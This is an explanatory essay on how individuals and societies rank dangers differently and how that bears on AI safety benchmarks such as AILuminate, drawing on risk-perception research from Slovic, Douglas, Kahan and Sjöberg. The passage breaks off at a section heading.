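# Cultural and Individual Differences in Ranking Dangers, and What They Mean for Universal AI Safety Metrics

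## Danger rankings and the parts of a safety metric

A danger ranking orders hazards or harms from worst to least bad. A person, a government agency or a whole public can hold one, and their rankings often differ. In the 1990s, the American public considered toxic waste sites the country's most serious environmental threat, while experts worried more about hazards such as indoor air pollution. The risk researchers Kunreuther and Slovic wrote in *Science, Values, and Risk* (1997) that the Environmental Protection Agency spent most of its budget on waste, mainly because the public feared it.

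Disagreements about how to rank dangers now matter for artificial intelligence, because one company's chatbot answers people in many countries. Outside organisations test such systems and publish the results so that buyers and regulators can compare them. They use a safety metric, which is a rule that turns observations of an AI system into a score or grade for how safe it is. Any such rule contains a danger ranking, even if nobody wrote it down, because it counts some failures, ignores others, and weights the ones it counts equally or unequally. If people rank dangers differently, those who produce a worldwide score need to explain whose ranking it uses.

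Engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using definitions from the OECD. The paper describes an AI safety benchmark, or standard test, from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a technology, an activity or a kind of AI output. Risk combines the chance that the hazard causes harm with how bad the harm would be. Severity is how bad the harm would be, regardless of its likelihood. A chatbot's instructions for growing anthrax are a hazard, and the harm they could do is very severe, but the risk depends on who reads them and whether that person has a laboratory. The benchmark is designed to detect hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm.

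### Coal mining by four measures

The ranking of dangers can depend on how risk is measured, and there is usually more than one way to measure it. Kunreuther and Slovic cite an example from Wilson and Crouch's 1982 book *Risk/Benefit Analysis*. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky as measured by accident deaths per ton of coal, but "marginally riskier" as measured by accident deaths per employee.

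US government figures allow a check. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970. Output rose from 560.4 million short tons in 1950 to 612.7 million in 1970, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*. A companion table, *Coal Mining Productivity, Selected Years, 1949-2011*, gives the tons mined per hour of work, and dividing output by that figure gives the total hours worked.

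| Measure | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per million hours worked | 0.87 | 0.98 | +12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Deaths per ton fell because a miner in 1970 dug three times as much coal in an hour as in 1950, so each ton took a third of the hours of exposure to danger. This outweighed a slight rise in deaths per hour worked. The average miner also seems to have worked more hours a year, so deaths per miner rose more steeply than deaths per hour.

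A 35% rise is more than marginal, but much of it comes from the choice of years. Mine deaths vary widely from year to year, and between 1951 and 1971 the rate per miner fell from 1.78 to 1.27 per thousand. Three-year averages around 1950 and 1970 are 1.43 and 1.53, a rise of about 7%, which fits the original wording well. The fall in deaths per ton depends much less on the years chosen, since that rate fell between each date and the next in the EIA table from 1949 to 1970.

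Kunreuther and Slovic argue that the right measure of risk depends on one's position. A country that needs a given amount of coal will care about deaths per ton, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per thousand workers. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope had already made the general argument in "Defining Risk" (1984). They held that defining risk is a political act, because the definition expresses its authors' values about which bad consequences matter most for the decision at hand. When they ranked six competing energy technologies by risk, the order changed with the definition.

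In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic later made the stronger claim that danger is real but risk is socially constructed, and that defining risk is an exercise in power. The coal figures don't fully support this. Once people have settled on a measure and a period, deaths per million tons is a matter of record, and a union and a ministry can agree on the figure while disagreeing about whether to use it. Slovic's claim is more convincing for rare events, such as a nuclear accident, where experts get their probability from a model with many assumptions. Both situations occur with AI systems, because anyone can count unsafe responses once people agree on what is unsafe, but the harm that follows mostly has to be estimated.

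### The parts of an AI safety metric

An AI safety metric has five parts: a list of harms, labels, severity weights, an aggregation rule and a population the result applies to. AILuminate has all five and is currently in use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports AILuminate grades for several leading models.

A safety metric starts with a list of dangers. AILuminate's has twelve categories, ranging from violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and "specialized advice" on elections, money, health and law. It leaves out bias, environmental impact and inaccurate medical advice. It also has no category for insulting a religion. Its hate category covers responses that demean people for sensitive personal characteristics, which is different from mocking a scripture. Designers also have to choose how finely to divide the list. Pollution assessors face a similar choice,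 and a report from the US National Academies discusses whether they should study a narrow class such as dioxins or the thousands of organochlorines together. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also tests whether a model still answers harmless requests. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score on AILuminate but should do badly on this index.

A label is the recorded judgement on one item, here "violating" or "nonviolating". MLCommons instructed three human raters to judge each sampled response by the written policy, regardless of their own beliefs, and took the majority judgement as the label. It then used those labels to train AI models that judge the remaining responses. Instructions also measurably affect the labels when the judge is an AI. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under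 twelve wordings of the prompt given to an AI judge. The twelve rankings agreed well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders. The safest and least safe models ranked the same under every wording, while the order of those in between varied. But for requests involving copyright, the share of responses judged harmful changed by 39.6 percentage points from one wording to another.

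A severity weight is the number by which a metric multiplies the rate of one kind of harm before adding it to the others. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) publish their weights in *HALF*, which scores language models for fairness. Bias in medicine, law, hiring or mental health has a weight of 3, bias in education, recommendation or translation 2, and bias in news summaries or general chat 1. They concede that the sorting involves subjective judgement and that medical translation, for example, would belong in the top tier. The weights reverse the order of two nearly tied OpenAI models. On a plain mean of the twelve test scores in the paper, GPT-4.1-mini leads o4-mini by 56.6 to 55.5 out of 100, but with the weights, o4-mini leads by 58.5 to 57.9. (The plain means are recalculated here because the column the paper calls unweighted does not match a plain mean of those scores.)

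AILuminate sets no explicit weights, but its scoring weights all twelve categories equally, because its test set has 1,000 prompts per category and the overall score is the percentage of all responses that violate the standard. Giving tax advice without a disclaimer therefore counts as much against a system as helping to make nerve gas. The weights also depend on how the categories are divided. If MLCommons had split specialised advice into its four fields, with 1,000 prompts for each, advice would carry four fifteenths of the weight instead of one twelfth.

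Aggregation is the rule for combining many judgements, rankings or scores into one. AILuminate combines raters' votes into a label, labels into a percentage, and converts the percentage into a grade from Poor to Excellent. For most grades, MLCommons compares the system with a reference, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. A system earns Very Good if its rate of violating responses is at most half the reference's, and Poor if it is at least three times the reference's. Excellent is the only grade with an absolute threshold, at most 0.1% violating responses. Because the other grades are relative, the same rate can earn a lower grade once the reference models improve.

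Any single figure leaves out information. According to a National Academies chapter on hazards and risks, summary measures can fail people who want to consider different injuries or deaths separately, for instance because they think certain individuals deserve special protection. AILuminate partly addresses this problem by publishing a grade for each hazard alongside the overall grade, so readers with other priorities can see where a system is weak.

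The last part of a safety metric is the population, the people for whom the score is supposed to hold. Ghosh and colleagues intend AILuminate for generic global use and treat all locales alike, but they list as a limitation that its prompts and guidelines follow US cultural norms. MLCommons now offers the test in English and French and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions, but the policy is the same in every language, so the French version applies the same norms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) instead assesses safety for one user at a time. It scores the likelihood of harm to that person from 1 to 7, and scores severity separately. Advice to take on major debt gets a 7 for likelihood if the person has no income.

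### Two systems and two communities

The simplest way to put the parts together is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖ fₖ

Here fₖ is the rate of unsafe responses for harm k, and wₖ is that harm's severity weight. The weights add up to 1, and a lower S means a safer system.

Take an invented case with three harms, two AI systems and two communities, X and Y, which stand for no real culture.

| Harm | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Weight in X | Weight in Y |
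|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | 2% | 4% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 2% | 3% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Religious insult | 10% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

X and Y agree on every failure rate in the table, but their weights rank the two systems in opposite orders. With X's weights, system A scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 and B scores 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.5, so A is safer. With Y's weights, A scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 5.0 = 6.0 and B scores 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.8, so B is safer by a wide margin.

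An evaluator who tried to stay neutral by weighting all three harms equally would still be choosing a ranking. The scores would be 4.7 for A and 3.0 for B, so the evaluator would side with Y. If weapons help and self-harm keep X's two-to-one proportion, B wins once religious insult gets more than about 17% of the total weight, which is a fairly low threshold. The aggregation rule also matters. Someone who judged each system only by its worst failure rate would compare A's 10% with B's 4% and choose B, whatever the weights. Reaching one weighted verdict for both communities requires merging the two sets of weights, and there are several rules for doing so.

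Changing the weights can reverse the order only because A is better on two harms and B on the third. If A had failed less often on all three, no set of positive weights could have put B ahead. The example is simplified, however, because X and Y use the same labels. If raters in Y called a critical answer about a prophet an insult and raters in X called it history, the failure rates would also differ, even before anyone chose weights.

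### Sources of disagreement and senses of "universal"

Y might give half of all weight to religious insult because its people believe that such insults start riots. This is a factual belief, so evidence could change it. Or they may expect no riots and hold that contempt for the sacred is a grave wrong in itself. In that case Y differs from X in values, and counting riots will not remove the difference. Kunreuther and Slovic give a clearer example of a difference in values when they ask whether fifty deaths in separate car crashes are equivalent to fifty in one airliner crash, since the number of deaths is not in dispute. Riots may also really follow such insults in Y and never in X. The two communities would then differ in actual exposure, and each could be right about its own situation.

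Differences in beliefs, exposure and values each belong in a different part of the metric. Mistaken beliefs call for better evidence. Exposure calls for a local estimate of how likely the harm is, kept separate from severity as *Safe for Whom?* keeps it, because a severity weight should leave out likelihood. The weights should reflect only differences in values. But a person's ranking of dangers combines beliefs, values and exposure, so weights copied from such rankings reflect all three.

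"Universal" is also ambiguous. A metric may be universal because evaluators apply it everywhere, because people everywhere accept it, or because it is valid everywhere, meaning that its ranking is correct or justified for all people, whether or not they accept it. AILuminate is designed to be applied everywhere, and Ghosh and colleagues call its core categories a baseline for all models in all regions. They also sought acceptance through a working group open to all participants, though they admit that the process had no public comment period. Neither wide use nor acceptance would make the ranking valid, since a metric can spread because influential companies use it, and people can agree on a mistake. Philosophers dispute whether any ranking is valid for everyone, but if one is, it could be valid even for people who reject it. If X and Y both agreed to equal weights, they would apply and accept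 the same metric, and B would rank as the safer system. Members of X could still ask whether it is right to count an insult as heavily as help with a weapon.

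## Why individuals rank dangers differently

Psychologists have been studying how people rank dangers since the 1970s. In their best-known method, the psychometric approach, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many scales, then look for patterns that explain why some hazards seem worse than others. This approach began with *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), for which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues questioned members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands.

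### From nine scales to two dimensions

The League members judged thirty activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to swimming and food colouring. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure in 2013 with the same list and nearly the same wording, so *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) describes it in detail.

One group first ranked the thirty activities by the risk of dying from each and gave the least risky a score of 10. An activity that seemed twice as risky got a 20. A separate group scored benefits in the same way. Both groups then decided whether each activity's risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk is, how new it is and how much people dread it.

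The researchers averaged these ratings over people, which left nine numbers for each hazard. Many of the numbers rise and fall together. Hazards that scientists understand poorly also tend to be new, for example. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few dimensions, called factors, while keeping as much as possible of the variation between hazards. A scale's loading on a factor is a number from −1 to 1 that tells how closely the two go together. Fox-Glassman and Weber give the loadings for both studies:

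| Meaning of a high rating | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Harm comes later | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Personal skill can avert harm | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Risk is old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
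| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| People dread it | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Mishaps are fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Two factors, now called unknown risk and dread risk, accounted for 80% of the variation between hazards in 1978 and 84% in 2013. A hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, poorly understood and slow to do harm, and high on dread risk if it is frightening, deadly and able to kill many people at once. These names fit the 2013 data better than the 1978 data, in which the dread scale loaded slightly more on the unknown factor than on the dread factor. The 1978 dread factor mostly measured whether mishaps are fatal.

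A hazard's place on the two dimensions should predict how risky people think it is. In 2013, people rated nuclear power 5.3 for dread and 6.0 for killing many people at once, compared with 2.6 and 4.1 for motor vehicles. They also rated nuclear power as riskier (64 versus 50), although motor vehicles kill far more people every year. Across all thirty hazards, the two dimensions explained about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk.

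But only dread had the expected effect. In 2013, people judged hazards that scored higher on unknown risk to be *less* risky, and this effect was about as large as dread's. This is probably because the hazards people knew least about were food colouring and preservatives, which few expect to die from, while handguns and police work are familiar and deadly. The 1978 answers don't show a general fear of the new either, since perceived risk correlated at 0.64 with dread but only 0.05 with newness.

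### Experts and lay people on thirty hazards

*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared the League members with students, members of the Active Club, a service club, and experts in risk assessment. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty hazards, while Active Club members ranked it eighth and experts 20th. The three lay groups agreed on much else, rating motorcycles, cars and handguns as very risky and vaccinations, home appliances and football as fairly safe. Experts ranked police work and mountain climbing lower than the lay groups did, but electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays higher.

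The researchers then collected the best estimates of annual deaths they could find, which covered 25 of the hazards. The experts' judgements followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's judgements correlated only moderately with the estimates.

The ratings on the nine scales suggest that experts and lay people disagreed about which features of nuclear power belong in a judgement of risk, and not simply because lay people had the numbers wrong. Experts gave much the same ratings as everyone else, so they too saw nuclear power as involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. However, their risk judgements were unrelated to any of the nine scales, while those of League members and students could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and deadliness together with their own estimates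 of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

Beliefs about accidents also played a part. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because prompt deaths exclude later cancers, and a respondent who counted those could reach a higher figure without being wrong. The question also assumed a disastrous year, so the answers don't show how likely people thought one was.

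### How much individuals differ

These results are averages across League members or experts, and individuals agree with each other much less than the averages do. For the 2013 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through the online labour market Mechanical Turk and dropped eight who had not read the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 33 judged risks. The average ranking from these 33 people had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the League members' ranking from decades before.

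Agreement within the group was weaker. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.37 for perceived risk. For 33 people, that means an average rank correlation of about 0.35 between pairs. The rankings of two Americans who took the same survey in the same month were therefore typically much less alike than the average rankings of Americans from two different generations. The League members had agreed more, with a coefficient of 0.50, probably because they were more alike to begin with.

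Feelings are one source of these differences. On the dread scale, people rate whether they can think about a hazard calmly or fear it at gut level. Later research by Slovic and others found that people who like an activity tend to judge its benefits as high and its risks as low, while people who dislike it do the opposite. A keen hunter and someone who hates hunting may therefore rank its danger differently even if they know the same accident figures. The thirty-hazard studies couldn't detect this tendency in individuals, because one group judged risks and another judged benefits.

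Experience matters too, including what people have seen on the news. The 2013 respondents answered in August, a few weeks after an airliner crashed in San Francisco and a mass shooting in Florida left seven people dead. On a scale from killing one person at a time to killing many at once, they rated handguns and general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) about two points higher than the League members had. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that recent news made such events easy to recall, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

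Most people also can't check for themselves whether a reactor or a pesticide is safe, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who manage or regulate it.

### The white male effect

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans from the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the health of the American public, from 1 for almost none to 4 for high. White men's ratings averaged about 2.8 across all hazards, compared with 3.1 for white women and nonwhite men and 3.3 for nonwhite women. White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women on all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly only on stress.

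Slovic recalled in Science News' *Risky Business* that the team "just happened" to split the data by race and gender. A pattern found by chance needs confirmation, and this sample included only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups. A larger survey supports the pattern, at least for environmental risks. In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2005) surveyed 1,844 Americans and found average ratings of these risks of 2.83 for white men, 3.13 for white women, 3.31 for Black women and 3.33 for Black men.

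Not all white men saw little risk. Flynn and colleagues started with the white man who had the lowest average rating and added others in order until the remaining white men matched the rest of the sample. This took 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. (*Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a later paper on the effect, puts the group at 30%.) The 246 were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and they trusted institutions more:

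| Statement | 246 low-risk white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that we can trust those who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Agree that government and industry can be trusted to manage technological risks | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Agree that society may impose a very small risk without consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| Disagree that residents should be able to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |

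Flynn and colleagues weakened this comparison by selecting the 246 people for their low ratings. They counted another 124 people with ratings in the same low range, mostly white women, among everyone else. The table may therefore describe people who see little risk, whatever their race or sex. Being a white man also explained only about 11% of the differences in people's average ratings (a correlation of 0.33).

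Some researchers attribute the differences between men and women to biology or to women's role as carers, but neither explains why nonwhite men rate risks as high as white women do. Others suggest that women and minorities rate risks higher because they know less about technology. Yet the differences persist among people with the same education, and Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which female physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did.

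Flynn and colleagues favour a social explanation. White men may see less risk because they control many technologies and benefit from them, while others have less power and are more exposed to harm. In their survey, 45% of white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, and the share was about 20 percentage points higher among nonwhite respondents. Differences in exposure can't fully explain the effect, since people were rating the risk to the American public and not to themselves. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* reports the effect even among residents of "Cancer Alley", an industrial stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana where pollution is plain to see.

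The 1994 data could not be used to test whether power and trust were the cause. Braman and colleagues cite Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) as evidence that feelings of powerlessness and distrust play a role, but that race and sex still predict ratings after accounting for those feelings. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues argue instead that some white men dismiss dangers when critics attack activities central to their cultural identity. The label may also be too narrow, because in one study mentioned by Braman and colleagues, Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks as low as white men did.

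### Criticism of the psychometric approach

The psychometric approach explains differences between hazards better than differences between people, partly because researchers averaged the data across people before analyzing it, which removed individual differences. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) objected in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"* that the early studies distinguished only experts from lay people and seemed to treat dread or novelty as properties of the hazard. But dread can't be a property of a vaccine if one person dreads vaccination and another doesn't.

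Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, found that the scales explained less of people's risk judgements when the data were not averaged across people. They also explained less, by about the same amount, when used to distinguish people rather than hazards. As a remedy, Bronfman and colleagues place the hazards on a common set of dimensions and then relate each person's risk judgements to those dimensions. Two people can then see nuclear power the same way but give dread different weight, much as communities X and Y agreed on failure rates but not on weights. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defends the classic approach more strongly and argues that its factors may also explain differences between people, though it too starts from aggregated data.

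Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics makes a broader criticism in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002). He argues that the psychometric scales and trust only partly explain why people accept or reject a technology. One missing element is the belief that a technology tampers with nature. Factor analysis can't discover such a concern because it only condenses the scales that researchers put in, and none of the nine measures concerns about nature or morality. Explaining more of the variation on the same scales would not answer this objection.

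Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm*, also disputes the contrast between experts and the public, arguing that experts judge risks much as the public does, except that they rate the risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller. This may be because they know their own field better, but people who already consider a technology safe may also be more willing to work with it. The 1979 comparison partly supports him, because experts and lay people gave similar ratings on the nine scales and the same two factors emerged in every group. But experts ranked swimming and X-rays higher than lay people did, which a habit of judging risk by the number of deaths can explain and responsibility for managing risks can't.

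Sjöberg also distinguishes social trust, roughly the belief that experts mean well, from what he calls epistemic trust, roughly the belief that they know enough. An honest and friendly official won't reassure someone who doubts the science.

### Errors and concerns

Some of these differences come from factual errors that information could correct. A person may think that most handgun deaths happen in massacres, or be wrong about how many people X-rays kill each year. Such errors explain part of the gap between experts and lay people.

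Information can't settle whether an involuntary death is worse than a voluntary one, or whether a hazard that could kill thousands at once deserves extra weight. Experts left both features out of their risk judgements, though they saw them as clearly as anyone. The question asked for the risk of dying, so League members arguably misunderstood it, but that doesn't make them wrong to care about these features.

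Dread and distrust can come from missing information or from a person's values. Fear of a reactor may fade once a person learns what an accident could do, and if it remains, it probably reflects something the person cares about. Trust depends partly on an institution's record, which people can look up, but whether residents should be able to close a plant is a value judgment about who should decide. Flynn and colleagues predicted that statistics alone would not persuade other people to share white men's view. Their survey also doesn't show that this view was accurate, because they never compared anyone's ratings with actual harm.

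People who rank a danger highly don't always want more done about it. In 2013, people gave handguns the highest risk score of all thirty hazards, yet on average they considered the current level of risk about acceptable. That average could mean that most people accept the risk, or that those who want guns to be much safer are offset by those who would tolerate more danger. Using such scores as severity weights assumes that perceived risk measures how much people want a harm prevented. The League members' answers gave some support for this assumption, with a correlation of 0.66 to 0.75 between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it, but in 2013 the correlation was at most 0.25 and not statistically significant.

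## Why societies rank dangers differently

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the way people rank dangers depends on how they organise their lives together. They claimed that people notice dangers that help them defend their own institutions and overlook dangers that would discredit those institutions. On this view, people who disagree about nuclear power are partly disagreeing about what kind of society is best. This cultural theory of risk competes with a simpler explanation, that societies fear different things because different things threaten them.

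### Group and grid

Douglas described social life along two dimensions, group and grid. Group is how much people depend on one another and act together. Grid is how much rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. An army is high on both, since soldiers rely on each other and take orders according to rank, while traders at a flea market are low on both. Each dimension can be high or low, which gives four ways of life.

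In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Kahan divides the theory into two claims. The first is that beliefs about danger support some ways of life better than others, because calling an act dangerous gives people a reason to forbid it and to blame whoever does it. The second is that people adopt the beliefs that support their own way of life. For example, ancient Jews expected fever and blight if they broke God's commandments. Kahan imagines a group in modern Manhattan with a similar social structure, whose members might blame floods and fires on industry and excessive consumption.

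For nuclear power, the theory gives these predictions:

| Way of life | Group | Grid | Typical view of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | High | The danger is small, and alarm is an attack on the competence of those in charge |
| Individualism | Weak | Low | The danger is small, and alarm leads to restrictions on business |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Low | The danger is great, and it comes from industries that also create inequality |
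| Fatalism | Weak | High | Precautions will make no difference |

The theory distinguishes people by which dangers they fear, rather than by how fearful they are. Someone who isn't worried about reactor waste may be very worried about crime, sexual freedom or disrespect for authority.

The 1982 book described only three forms of organisation, as Kirkus Reviews noted: hierarchies, markets and a "border" of egalitarian voluntary groups that criticise both. Douglas and Wildavsky put Friends of the Earth on the border but considered the Sierra Club, also an environmental group, fairly hierarchical. Their view of the Sierra Club fits poorly with the prediction that hierarchists play down environmental dangers.

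### Dake's and Kahan's scales

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, first tested the theory with questionnaires. He used statements from two opinion surveys in San Francisco and Oakland to build scales for hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism, and later added one for fatalism. For example, a person who agreed that the world needs a "fairness revolution" scored higher on egalitarianism.

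Kahan sees two faults in these scales. People's answers within one scale were often inconsistent, and many people scored high on rival scales. If someone is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, the theory makes no definite prediction about what that person will fear.

Kahan and his colleagues therefore replaced Dake's scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and measures grid, and the other runs from individualism to communitarianism and measures group. A typical item on the second scale is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Each person gets one position on each scale, so nobody can be at both ends.

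This change left out fatalism. In Kahan's scheme, a person with weak group and high grid is a hierarchical individualist, such as a rancher who resents outside interference but expects his family and ranch hands to defer to him. Kahan admits he never understood why such a life would make anyone fatalistic. He may be right about the rancher, but some people do think precautions are useless, and his scales don't identify them.

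### Cultural cognition

Douglas and Wildavsky held that people believe in certain dangers because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Social scientists distrust this kind of explanation, since a way of life isn't an agent that can give people the beliefs that sustain it. Kahan and his colleagues instead propose a psychological mechanism, which they call cultural cognition. People depend on their group for friendship, status and self-respect, and can lose all three by doubting what the others believe. So, without noticing, they give more credit to evidence that supports the group's beliefs.

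An experiment on nanotechnology tested the idea on a subject that about 80% of Americans knew little or nothing about. The researchers gave some of their 1,850 participants balanced information about its risks and benefits and gave the others none. They then estimated, for people of two opposite outlooks, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks:

| Outlook | No information | Balanced information |
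|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 61% | 86% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 61% | 23% |

People who had agreed before they knew anything about nanotechnology disagreed sharply after reading the same text about it. Differences in prior exposure or in the quality of the evidence each side saw can't explain their opposite reactions. However, the percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and people with mixed values would fall in between.

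Another experiment tested whether people's belief in a scientific finding depends on how well the proposed remedy fits their values. Participants read a news report on scientists' finding that humans were causing dangerous global warming. In one version the scientists recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other, more nuclear power. Hierarchists and individualists were more likely to believe the finding in the nuclear version, although the remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming.

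Which group sees more risk depends on the hazard. In a study of 1,500 Americans, hierarchical individualists saw *more* risk than egalitarian communitarians in vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Kahan attributes this to the vaccine's association with premarital sex and with government health programmes.

### How much worldviews explain

Lennart Sjöberg, who also criticised the psychometric approach, thinks cultural theory is probably wrong. His *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998) reported that in mainly European studies, Dake's scales explained only about 5% of the differences between people's risk judgements. *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998) similarly found very weak, though statistically significant, correlations between 1,022 people's answers to Dake's questionnaire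 and their views of 20 risks.

Since the scales might simply work better in their country of origin, Sjöberg gave the American version to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. They rated 36 problems facing society and the risk of 51 technologies and environmental hazards. He then calculated how much of the differences between people various measures explained, on average:

| Measures used | Social problems | Risks |
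|---|---|---|
| Dake's three worldview scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction and sensitivity | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All of these plus worldviews | 39.5% | 48.7% |

Sensitivity is only a person's average rating of the other items, so it explains how worried people are and not what worries them most, even though it seems to explain much more than worldviews do. Someone who rates every hazard 20 points higher than a neighbour still ranks them in the same order. For rankings, the better comparison is between worldviews and trust. Trust explained much more than worldviews did for social problems, partly because respondents had rated how well officials handled that same problem. For risks, trust explained slightly less than worldviews did, and neither explained much.

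Even the 9.3% may overstate the support for the theory. Dake's egalitarian scale includes an item on whether racial injustice is a very serious problem. Racial injustice is also one of the 36 problems, and concern about it had a correlation of 0.59 with the scale. Concern about the dangers of nuclear energy, which is much closer to the theory's original subject, had a correlation of only 0.29.

Defenders of the theory have blamed the low figures on unreliable scales. Researchers measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer related items consistently, and often treat 0.7 as the minimum. Dake's scales had alphas between 0.60 and 0.73 in Fresno. But Sjöberg calculated that correcting for unreliability would raise the share explained in earlier studies only from 5% to 7%. Kahan's scales are more reliable, with alphas consistently above 0.7 in American samples.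 He reports that they explain views on environmental risks, guns and abortion better than education, income, personality or political ideology do.

This research doesn't fully separate culture from politics. Sjöberg found that Dake's scales and political attitudes explained nearly the same concerns, and he considers the scales a variation on familiar political themes. Kahan controls for ideology partly through people's political self-descriptions, but his worldview items ask about government regulation, women's rights and the distribution of wealth. His worldview scales may therefore be a more detailed measure of politics.

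The dispute is partly about how to describe a weak relationship. Peters and Slovic, in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, called worldviews and emotionally charged images highly predictive of how Americans saw nuclear power. Sjöberg objects that, on average, each of their worldview scales explained less than 4% of the differences in people's concerns, and even less for health risks. He also complains that researchers can always produce an impressive gap by comparing extreme groups.

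A correlation of 0.3 between worldview and perceived risk explains only 9% of the differences between people, so a worldview predicts little about what one particular person fears. Yet people one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average on the worldview scale would still differ from those one standard deviation below by 0.6 standard deviations in perceived risk. A gap of that size between groups can split a vote or a panel of raters.

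The American origin of the evidence is a harder problem. Dake's items performed poorly when researchers translated them into languages such as Swedish, and Kahan expects that his own would too. Douglas thought Kahan's measure of hierarchy had an American feel. Kahan replies that a Swede may hold the same underlying values but attach no meaning to a statement about "welfare cheats", so researchers need new items for each society. He also expects the dangers people fight over to depend on their society's history, so hierarchists in England may not share American hierarchists' views on guns.

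This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the theory as an explanation of differences *between* societies. If both the items and the disputed dangers have to be discovered separately in each society, the theory can't predict how Sweden's ranking will differ from America's. Kahan accepts that limit and describes cultural cognition as an account of conflicts within societies.

### Hazard ratings across countries

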